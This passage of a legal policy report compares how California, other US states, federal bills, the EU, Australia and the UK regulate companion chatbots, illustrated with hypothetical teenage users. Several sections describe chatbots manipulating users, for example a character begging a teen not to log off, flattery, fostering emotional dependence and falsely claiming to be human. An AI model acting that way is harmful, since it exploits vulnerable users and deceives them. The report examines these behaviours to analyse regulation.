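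Age checks will depend on how a user reaches the chatbot. Eichen and Leong explain that another California law requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and send apps a signal showing whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. In a web browser, where that signal may not exist, operators will have to follow rules that the state's attorney general is writing for social media. Under the proposed rules, operators could use facial analysis or government identification but could not rely on a user's own statement of age. A teenager whose tablet has the wrong age on it might therefore be treated as an adult in the app but not on the website.

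### What the label triggers

The table treats California's two statutes as one, as they will apply from July 2027, and compares them with New York's companion law and the GUARD Act substitute, which is still a bill.

| | California | New York | GUARD Act substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for children | At the start and every three hours | At the start of every conversation, for all chatbots |
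| Suicide protocol | For all users, with extra steps for children | For all users | None |
| Minors | Allowed, with limits on memory, time and content | No added limits in the companion law | Banned from AI companions |
| Age checks | Determine age, or treat everyone as a child | None | Verify every companion user |
| Maximum public penalty | $5,000 per child for a negligent violation; $15,000 if intentional | $15,000 a day | $250,000 per violation |
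| Private suits | Yes | No | No |

New York's protocol must detect when a user, adult or child, expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer them to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. The GUARD Act has no such requirement. It would criminalize offering any chatbot, companion or not, while knowing or recklessly ignoring that it induces minors to kill or injure themselves. That wouldn't cover a chatbot that replied to Dana with sympathy but no hotline number, because it wouldn't be inducing her to do anything.

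In California, SB 243 and Adam's Law set different conditions for private suits. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, a child must have suffered actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. That restriction makes sense for a law with so many detailed duties, since families could otherwise sue over minor violations.

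New York may be adding rules for minors. The New York State Senate's *General Business Law* lists an Article 48 directly after the companion law, and its title describes a prohibition on unsafe AI companion features for minors. If the article is in force or soon will be, New York's law will be closer to California's than the table shows.

### Washington, Oregon and the laws about conversation in general

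Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. The laws differ more in which chatbots they cover. Seven of the states, including Washington and Oregon, generally limit their laws to chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship across several interactions.

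Gluck and Fryc classify the original bill for Washington's HB 2225 as following New York's behaviour-based model. The law takes effect in 2027 and goes further than the other statutes in preventing deception about whether a chatbot is human. Companies must prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to *any* user, a duty that several other states impose only for minors. This duty would have applied to the characters in *Garcia* that allegedly claimed to be real people.

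Oregon's SB 1546, which also takes effect in 2027, requires the more demanding suicide protocol. Most state laws require little beyond a referral, but Oregon also requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what a chatbot does if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. If Dana typed the same sentence again ten minutes after seeing a hotline number, repeating the number might not be enough. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to plan for repeated or severe signs of crisis. Shortly before Oregon enacted its bill, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that it allowed individuals to sue.

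Both states require added protection for minors against sexual content and against designs that manipulate them into talking longer or becoming emotionally dependent. These duties usually apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. A company that never asks users' ages therefore has an advantage over one that does. California tried to solve this problem by requiring every operator either to determine users' ages or to apply the protections to everyone.

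Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid most of the argument over companionship. According to Tobey and colleagues, their laws cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video, with exceptions for business uses and narrow functions. Dana's assistant easily fits this description, regardless of whether it meets her social needs or who raised the subject of her parents. Professor Ada probably fits too unless an exception applies, though a maker of spelling tutors could reasonably question the need for a suicide protocol.

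Colorado requires companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, and its attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026. Connecticut forbids companies from offering a companion to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it is *capable* of certain harmful interactions. This closely resembles the California bill that Newsom vetoed. The standard is severe if courts take it literally, because almost any language model can say something harmful if a teenager tries hard enough, and companies can easily foresee this.

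### The GUARD Act and the House package

The original GUARD Act would have required age verification for AI chatbots in general. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that it could have applied to nearly every AI-powered chatbot or search tool. The substitute version would require verification only for AI companions, but every chatbot would still have to disclose that it is AI and doesn't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

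For companion chatbots, the federal bill would require companies to freeze every existing account until its owner proved they were an adult, and to check again periodically. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. An age signal from an operating system would count only if it came from verified identification, so the signal California relies on might not qualify.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December.

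The sponsors argue that companions can manipulate emotions and take advantage of children's immaturity, exposing them to grooming, addiction and self-harm. On that view, a ban is the obvious remedy because the relationship itself is dangerous, and providing a hotline number doesn't end it. The bill's findings describe protecting children from such companions as "a compelling governmental interest". The sponsors use this wording in anticipation of a First Amendment challenge, in which a court might apply strict scrutiny.

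EFF accepts that the concerns are real and that the substitute is an improvement, but it objects that the definition is vague and could cover customer-service bots trained to recognise frustration. The exclusion for narrow programs addresses much of that worry, since a bank's bot that can only discuss accounts isn't an AI chatbot under the bill. EFF's objection is stronger for general-purpose assistants, which no exclusion covers and which millions of people confide in. With a possible penalty of $250,000 per violation, a cautious company might block every teenager or stop its assistant from responding to feelings at all. If it blocked teenagers, someone like Dana could no longer study chemistry with the assistant or confide in it.

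EFF also defends parents' right to decide, giving the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. The substitute is stricter than EFF's phrase "significant hurdles" implies, because it bans minors from companions and makes no exception for parental consent. The parent's easiest way to comply would be to pass the age check and share an adult account with the child, which suggests the law was not thought through very carefully.

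The House of Representatives took a milder approach. On June 29, 2026, it passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, as Roll Call reported in *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The package combined twelve bills on children's online safety and would require parental controls for AI chatbots, among many other services. The SAFE Bots Act, which covers chatbots that talk to minors, had been added earlier in the year. Senators who preferred their own bill, which had a tougher duty of care for online platforms, opposed the House version. That package, too, seems not to have reached final passage by December.

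### Child safety and federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides state law when Congress expressly says so or when the two conflict, a principle called pre-emption. Companies often favour pre-emption because one national rule is easier to follow than twelve state rules with different definitions. A federal statute can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them add protections.

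President Donald Trump's administration has opposed state AI laws in general. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, an executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with burdensome rules. The order can't pre-empt state law as an act of Congress could, but it told officials to draft a proposal for Congress that would pre-empt state AI laws, except otherwise lawful ones on child safety. That exception applies only to the proposal, so it does not formally prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law, though such a suit would be awkward because the administration had just promised to leave those laws alone.

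Congress has treated child safety similarly. The compromise that passed the House would let states enforce stricter laws than the KIDS Act. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated it, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". The GUARD Act substitute also preserves any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users.

That phrase would be hard to apply to California's law. Adam's Law lets teenagers use companions, which the GUARD Act would forbid, but it also limits memory and flattery, which the GUARD Act doesn't address. A court could find California's law more protective in some respects and less in others. The conflict might not matter much in practice, because a company could obey both laws by keeping minors off its companions. The bill also doesn't expressly void less protective state laws.

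The child-safety label therefore gives legislators a good reason to write chatbot laws about children. Adam's Law has "children's safety" in its official title and would easily qualify as a child-safety law. SB 243 is harder to classify because its crisis protocol protects users of every age. New York's companion law does not distinguish between adults and children, so a future federal statute that exempted only child-safety laws from preemption could override it.

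## How EU law classifies companion chatbots

American legislators who wanted special rules for companion chatbots first had to define them. The European Union has not yet defined them, and its main AI law, the AI Act, has no category for them. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that the EU had no specific legal framework for companions, although the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) might apply.

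The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their purpose and the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, sets heavy requirements for high-risk systems, requires certain other systems to disclose that they are AI, and places few requirements on the rest. It has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The Act has applied in stages since February 2025. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the later stages and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

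Suppose Luis, the 16-year-old with the role-play app, lives in Lisbon. The Act applies to his app even if the company is in California, because the company offers it in the EU. The company's duties depend on four yes-or-no questions, and more than one answer can be yes.

| Question | Likely answer for Luis's app | Consequence of a yes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it manipulate or exploit people in a way that causes significant harm? (Article 5) | No, without strong evidence | Ban | February 2025 |
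| Is it high-risk? (Article 6 and Annex III) | No, unless it infers emotions from voices or faces | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Does it interact directly with people? (Article 50) | Yes | Tell users that it is AI | August 2026 |
| Does the company make a general-purpose AI model? (Chapter V) | Usually no | Document the model; test the most powerful ones for systemic risk | August 2025 |

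### Proving manipulation and significant harm

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but a regulator has to prove four things:

1. The system uses such a technique.
2. The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
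4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision, so it is easier to apply to a companion app for teenagers. It may not protect a lonely adult. Loneliness could count as a social situation, but the Act's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

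The first ban covers techniques that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour, even if that wasn't their aim. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous exercise, which the ban could cover even if the maker never intended it. But the ban also uses the word "purposefully", which seems to require intent. If courts read it that way, the ban would be almost useless against a chatbot that learned manipulative behaviour in training. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice doesn't appear to have interpreted the ban yet.

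Significant harm can be psychological and, according to the Act's preamble, can accumulate over time. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One example in the guidelines is a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make its users dependent.

Suppose Luis types good night and his character begs him to stay. If he loses twenty minutes of sleep once, the harm isn't significant. The case would be much stronger if the company's own experiments showed that pleading characters kept teenagers online for two more hours a night, and doctors linked those hours to depression. Likely harm is enough, so the regulator wouldn't have to wait for a death. The company could still argue that Luis knew he was talking to software and stayed because he liked it. That argument is serious under the first ban,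 which protects informed decisions, but weaker under the second, because a 16-year-old's enjoyment of the attention is part of what the app would be exploiting.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, reviewed the design and legal terms of five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They asked whether the apps' "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, might fall under Article 5. Most of these patterns probably don't, since many of those recorded concern prices and subscriptions, and an unwanted monthly fee is rarely a significant harm. A confusing cancellation screen may still break consumer law.

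A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators will want very good evidence before imposing such a severe penalty, and none appears to have used the article against a companion app.

Two newer bans will be easier to enforce. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that since December 2, 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The bans cover systems built for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such material or lack reasonable safeguards against it. Some companion apps generate pictures of their characters. If a user could give a character a classmate's face and ask for a nude, a regulator would not have to prove that anyone's behaviour was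 distorted or that significant harm followed.

### Why a companion is seldom high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is, or is part of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. A chatbot that its maker sells as a treatment for depression could qualify as a medical device of this kind. Some talking toys could also be high-risk if they need such an assessment. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes talking stuffed animals for children as young as three. An app that promises only company and comfort will usually fall outside this category.

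An AI system can also be classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act if its use is listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* names biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields Annex III covers. Annex III does not list friendship or romance.

Oddly, this means that Professor Ada, the algebra tutor with a cartoon face, is probably high-risk if a school uses it to evaluate what pupils have learned, while the app whose character calls Luis by a pet name is not. Annex III mostly covers systems that help an institution make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or admit, and Luis's app isn't used to make such decisions about him. The drafters had good reasons to worry about biased decisions, but a list built around them doesn't cover the harm that a relationship with a chatbot can cause.

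If its chatbot were classified as high-risk, the company would have to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, check its training data, keep technical records, provide for human oversight and report serious incidents. Most of these duties for Annex III systems will apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than the original Act provided.

### Does reading someone's messages count as emotion recognition?

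Companion apps could most plausibly qualify as high-risk under the Annex III entry for emotion recognition, because they constantly respond to their users' moods. But the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from *biometric* data, meaning data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

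Under the Commission's guidelines, the definition covers inferring emotions from how a person types, such as the rhythm of the keystrokes, but not from the content of a text. A broader reading could treat writing as behaviour, which would make the way Luis writes a behavioural characteristic. The guidelines' reading seems to fit the wording better, because "I would rather not be alive" reveals Luis's state of mind through its meaning and not through any measurement of his body or habits.

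The result is still hard to defend as policy. If Luis types that sentence, the app can infer despair without becoming an emotion recognition system. If he says it aloud, the app probably is one if it infers despair from his trembling voice, but probably not if it only transcribes his speech and analyses the words. A company could avoid the category by switching off the analysis of tone, although its chatbot could still infer nearly as much about him.

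In schools and workplaces, the Act bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Professor Ada could not use a classroom webcam to detect boredom but could respond to a pupil who typed that he was bored.

Rauh and colleagues recommend updating Annex III, under the criteria in Article 7, to classify AI services with significant potential for forming relationships as high-risk. But Article 7 lets the Commission add new uses by itself only within the fields that Annex III already lists, and none of them obviously includes companionship. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add a new field, and the 2026 amendments did not add one.

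### Telling users that they are talking to AI

For most companion apps, that leaves the transparency duty in Article 50. Fraser and colleagues write that companion chatbots had been treated as a "low-risk" application with only these basic duties. The maker must design the chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The 2026 amendments didn't postpone this duty, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

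Rauh and colleagues doubt that a single notice is enough for an app whose business depends on frequent and intimate conversation. New York requires a reminder every three hours, and the EU could do the same. But reminders mainly help people who are confused about what they are talking to, and other users may remain just as attached however many they read. Fraser and colleagues point out that users typically know their companion isn't a real person and still find the relationship meaningful.

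Under the exception for obvious cases, an app called "AI Girlfriend" might not need a notice at all, but its name no longer justifies leaving one out if the chatbot later claims to be a real woman. Unlike Washington's new statute, Article 50 doesn't expressly forbid such a claim. A regulator could reasonably argue, though, that a company hasn't designed its system to inform people they are talking to an AI if the system goes on to contradict that information.

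Article 50 also requires AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a machine-readable mark. Systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. The mark helps other software detect a fake photograph, but it does little for the person chatting.

### Could a companion's harms be a "systemic risk"?

Chapter V of the AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose AI models to document each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A companion company that retrains someone else's model usually does not have these duties, because under Commission guidelines it generally becomes a model provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

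Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Rauh and colleagues suggest that the models in companion apps might count as models with systemic risk because of the known risk of harm, including death, but this doesn't fit the Act's definition very well.

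A companion chatbot's danger comes largely from its persona, its memory and the hours people spend with it, and a mediocre model is enough for all three. Rauh and colleagues thought the models in the five apps were far from the state of the art.

Their reading has some support, because the Commission can designate a less powerful model if its capabilities *or impact* are equivalent, considering factors such as its number of users. A very popular companion model might qualify on that basis. Even then, its maker would have to assess systemic risks as the Act defines them, and one teenager's dependence on a character would be hard to fit into that definition.

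The argument is stronger for the models behind leading general-purpose assistants, which are likely to exceed the computing threshold. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model makers lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks to assess. That risk concerns large populations and powerful decision-makers, but a tendency to flatter users could qualify if it influenced millions of them. The homework assistant that Dana confides in could therefore receive closer EU supervision than Luis's app, only because it runs on a more powerful model.

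### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against a companion app under the GDPR, which covers companies that process the personal data of people in the EU, whatever product they sell. The Garante therefore didn't need a separate legal category for companion chatbots. Companion apps collect unusually sensitive data. The GDPR sets stricter rules for what users write about their health or sex lives, and a company will often need their explicit consent to process it.

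In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika had no real age check, and the Garante was concerned that it gave children replies unsuitable for their age. The Garante also found that the privacy notice was inadequate and that Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for processing children's data, since children can't validly enter into one.

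In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had not verified users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. The age checks Luka had added since the first order were still deficient. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how the company used personal data to train its model.

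American plaintiffs who call a missing age check a design defect have to prove that it injured someone. The Garante could treat the missing check as a breach in itself, because a company can't protect children's data properly if it doesn't know which users are children. But data protection law deals only indirectly with emotional dependence. If Luka had obtained valid consent, written a clear notice and kept children out, it could have offered adults an equally possessive companion without committing the violations in the Garante's decision.

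An order to stop processing data can also cut users off from a chatbot they are attached to. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to a product's withdrawal as a potentially harmful trait of AI companions. This does not justify tolerating unlawful processing, but a regulator could warn adult users before an app becomes unavailable.

Rauh and colleagues found similar data protection problems in other apps. Linky and Nomi did not give the required information about users' rights. Both also stated that they could use data for "any purpose", which contradicts the GDPR's rule that companies must collect data for specific purposes. HiWaifu's terms were unclear about whether it shared messages with third parties, and Paradot's were unclear about how much users could control tracking.

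The five apps' terms of service also implied that users were solely responsible for the chatbot's output and their own safety. Several companies reserved the right to change the terms immediately and without notice. Some required disputes to be resolved in a particular place, such as California or Singapore, which Rauh and colleagues considered incompatible with EU consumers' rights. They recommend that authorities investigate these problems now, under existing law.

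### Chatbots under the new Product Liability Directive

People seeking compensation for an injury will soon be able to use a new Product Liability Directive. It expressly defines software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and software used online as a service. This largely settles whether software is a product, a question that still divides American courts.

Member states must pass national laws to apply the directive, which covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. Since chatbots change constantly, lawyers will argue about which directive covers a particular one. An update can make an old product count as new if it substantially modifies the product. A small bug fix to Luis's app wouldn't qualify, but a new memory system that created a danger the company had never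 assessed probably would.

As under American strict liability, the person suing doesn't have to prove carelessness. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health. Psychological harm matters most for companion chatbots, but Luis would need medical evidence of it. A diagnosis of depression could be enough, but unhappiness or a habit of talking to his character until three in the morning would not.

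The directive leaves some room for the American argument about ideas and design. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product, so a company could argue that its chatbot's replies are information. The better view is that a chatbot's tendency to produce dangerous replies is a property of the software. Courts must judge a product's safety partly by its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning, and it would be strange to assess these for a chatbot while ignoring what it writes.

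The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

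The presumption about safety rules makes the AI Act's categories matter in compensation cases. If Luis's app were high-risk, his lawyers could look for failures in its risk management and ask the court to presume a defect. Because the app probably has only a transparency duty, there are far fewer rules they could show it had broken, however dangerous it was.

### Duties for companions in the proposed KIDS Act

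The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, dated September 17, 2026, would create some of those missing rules. It is unrelated to the American package with a similar name. The proposal is mostly about social media, but Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that are accessible to minors.

*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the main duties. Companies would have to avoid features that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety required it. Companies would also have to assess risks before release, and all but small companies would have to monitor them afterwards.

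These duties resemble those in California's Adam's Law, but much of the American argument over definitions does not arise. Roeingh points out that the distinction between the two categories matters little legally because the same duties apply to both. Dana's assistant would therefore have to meet the same standard as Luis's app, even if the assistant's maker never intended it for companionship. Companies would still have reason to argue that a narrow tutor or a bank's customer-service bot belongs to neither category.

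Under the proposal, companies would have to make difficult judgements about what counts as dependency. A character that tells Luis it can't live without him is an easy case, but a patient, sympathetic assistant could also become the only one a teenager talks to. Roeingh notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce agreeable, human-like behaviour without anyone designing a persona. The wording on "system behaviors" may partly fill this gap, since a company would be responsible for the behaviour however it arose.

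The safety exception is a sensible answer to one objection to the memory limit. If Dana mentioned suicide on Monday, her assistant could take that into account on Tuesday. The company would have to keep such information separate from the memories that make the chatbot feel like a friend, which is difficult when the same conversation contains both.

In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) explains that the safety duties would apply unless the company had established through an age check that a user was over 18. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce the rules for chatbots. The proposal would generally stop children under 13 from opening social media accounts, but not from using companions. In a later article, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) asks why parental controls should be enough for companions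 when they aren't for social media. In 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for both.

Others would prefer to extend the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. The campaign group CCDH (2026) wants the Commission to clarify that the act applies to all chatbots and to add them as a separate category in its 2027 review. This would be a bigger change than it appears, because the act's platform rules were written for services that spread users' posts to the public. They fit a private conversation between Dana and her assistant less well than an app where users publish characters for each other.

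### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026 the Commission also proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists social media, online shops, streaming and games among the services it would cover. The list omits chatbots, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal's general ban on manipulative design would apply to any business with an online interface. This would normally include companies that offer companion apps.

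The ban covers interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, it would not require proof of significant harm. If a character begged Luis not to cancel his subscription, the authorities could investigate without first showing that the plea was likely to make him ill. A plea not to go to bed is less clearly tied to economic behaviour, but a company that earns money from the extra time he spends chatting would have trouble arguing that there is no connection.

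The proposal might also do more for lonely adults. It would treat consumers as vulnerable if a misfortune or circumstance was grave enough to impair their judgement, and a recent bereavement could well qualify. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in certain cases that affect consumers across the EU. It could also add specific designs to the blacklist without new legislation, so it could respond if manipulative goodbyes became a standard feature of companion apps.

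Rauh and colleagues had urged legislators to use the Digital Fairness Act to update the lists of unfair terms and practices for generative AI, including companions. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) left open how well the proposal would protect consumers in relation to AI agents. Parliament and the Council can still change the text, and the rules would apply only twelve months after the act entered into force. If negotiations took two years, Luis would be 19 when the rules began to apply.

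## How Australia, the United Kingdom and China classify companion chatbots

Australia's rules for companion chatbots depend mainly on what a chatbot can generate, the United Kingdom's on where its content comes from, and China's on whether it imitates a person.

### Australia: what a chatbot can generate

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets industry bodies write safety codes for their own sectors. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can register a code, which makes it enforceable. According to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026), nine of these codes are meant to protect children from pornography, extreme violence and material on self-harm and eating disorders. MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026) reported that age checks for companion chatbots began on March 9, 2026.

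eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) covers stand-alone chatbots, along with pornography sites and file storage. Its main category for chatbots is "high impact generative AI". A chatbot falls into this category if users can produce material with it and it can generate any of five restricted kinds: pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, graphic violence, encouragement of or instructions for self-harm, and encouragement of or instructions for serious violence. The category excludes chatbots whose controls make the risk of such material "immaterial".

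This test doesn't mention companionship, so an impersonal program would meet it if it wrote suicide instructions on request. A virtual girlfriend chatbot that reliably avoided sex, violence and self-harm would not meet it, even if it acted possessively toward users.

The codes define a companion only for chatbots inside social media and messaging services. eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) defines an "AI companion chatbot feature" as one that can generate restricted material and is "designed to simulate personal relationships". A note limits these relationships to friendships and intimate partnerships, and distinguishes companions from productivity assistants. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) requires social media companies to assess the risks of such features. The designer's purpose therefore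 matters when a chatbot is inside a social network, but not when the same chatbot is on its own website.

### Risk tiers, age checks and reports

The company separately assesses the risk that Australians under 18 will generate each restricted kind of material. A role-play app could therefore be in Tier 1 for sexual material and Tier 3 for violence.

| Risk | Tier | Main duty for AI-generated material |
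|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Check ages and keep children away from the service or the material, where feasible and practicable |
| Moderate | 2 | Either do the same, or prevent the material, test the model regularly and fix what the tests find |
| Low | 3 | None of the code's specific measures |

Companies classify their own services, which is an obvious weakness. To limit the risk of misclassification, the code requires a written assessment by people with relevant skills, who must consider the service's purpose, its users' likely ages and any planned changes. A service that exists mainly to generate one restricted kind of material is automatically in Tier 1 for that kind.

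Acceptable age checks include photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks and a parent's confirmation. Asking users to state their own age isn't enough by itself. eSafety reviewed Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI and found that most relied on self-declared ages, according to CADE Project's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*.

Companies in the top two tiers must tell eSafety about significant changes that affect the risk to children. Within two months of a written request from eSafety, they must also report on their risk assessments, the steps they have taken and why those steps are appropriate. The code requires these reports only on request, although Fraser and colleagues describe them as annual. eSafety can't require the first report until a year after the code took effect, so it will probably have none before March 2027.

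The same companies need enough qualified staff to oversee safety. Nomi and Chub AI told eSafety that they had no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators. The code also applies to websites that distribute AI models for others to build on. These websites must require their customers to obey Australian content law and must act against those who don't, which may help eSafety reach small developers it would otherwise struggle to find.

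eSafety has made AI chatbots one of its first priorities under the codes, and a company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. But eSafety pursues systemic failures, not individual incidents, so one child's harmful conversation would usually be only evidence of a wider problem.

eSafety can also get results without a penalty. After it sent Character Technologies a legal notice in October 2025, the company reported that it had introduced or planned age checks, limits on open-ended chat and a system for analysing users' sentiment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies* (2026).

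### The United Kingdom: where the content comes from

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers three main kinds of service: those where users share content with each other, those that search several websites or databases, and those that publish pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, can act against a chatbot that fits one of these descriptions or is part of a service that does. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it interacts with only one user, doesn't search multiple sources and can't generate pornography.

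The British Parliament was mainly concerned with strangers' posts on social media and harmful pages in search results. A one-to-one chatbot's reply comes from neither another user nor a website, so it falls outside the British regulator's powers, although the same fact weakens a company's Section 230 defence in the United States.

The Act can therefore cover only some of a single assistant's functions. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) notes that the Act covers chatbots that people use as search engines, but generally not images and videos that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic.

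Many role-play apps fall within the UK's Online Safety Act because their users publish characters for each other. According to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*, Ofcom treats these apps as user-to-user services and whatever the user-made characters write as user-generated content. This rule doesn't apply to an identical character created by the company, although that character is no safer.

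### Two new British powers

In February 2026 the government promised to close the gap, after an outcry over sexualised fake images that users had made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that "all AI chatbot providers" would have to follow the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, DW reported. In March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but the government preferred to extend the Act, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

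The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers do this by regulation. It defines an "AI service" as any internet service that can generate AI content, regardless of how much of its content is AI-generated. This definition avoids the argument over what counts as a companion, but ministers can use the power only against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI for certain serious crimes. They must report their progress to Parliament by December 31, 2026 unless they have already presented draft regulations. In November, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* still described general-purpose assistants as having fallen outside the Online Safety Act.

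The limit to illegal content leaves out some dangerous chatbot content, such as encouragement of suicide or self-harm, according to Stephenson Harwood. Encouraging someone's suicide is a crime in England and Wales only if the person intends to encourage it, and it is difficult to attribute intent to software. Ministers could address this by using their new power to rewrite the Online Safety Act's provisions on bots.

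The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers a second power, which doesn't depend on illegality. They can require internet services to keep children under a chosen age away from a service or feature, or to restrict their access with measures such as curfews and time limits. In principle, they could let a 15-year-old use an assistant but not its memory or romantic characters. Ministers had until July 29, 2026 to report on progress and then have another twelve months to make regulations, so the rules might not exist until mid-2027.

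Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons objected to the government's plan, arguing that chatbots would probably need tailored rules and that these would complicate an Act that is already too prescriptive. The first point is persuasive, because duties to find and remove harmful posts make little sense for a private reply that the user reads as the model writes it. But it is a better argument for writing suitable rules than for leaving chatbots out, especially since Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. Ofcom published a discussion paper on companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on the same day.

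### China: whether the service imitates a person

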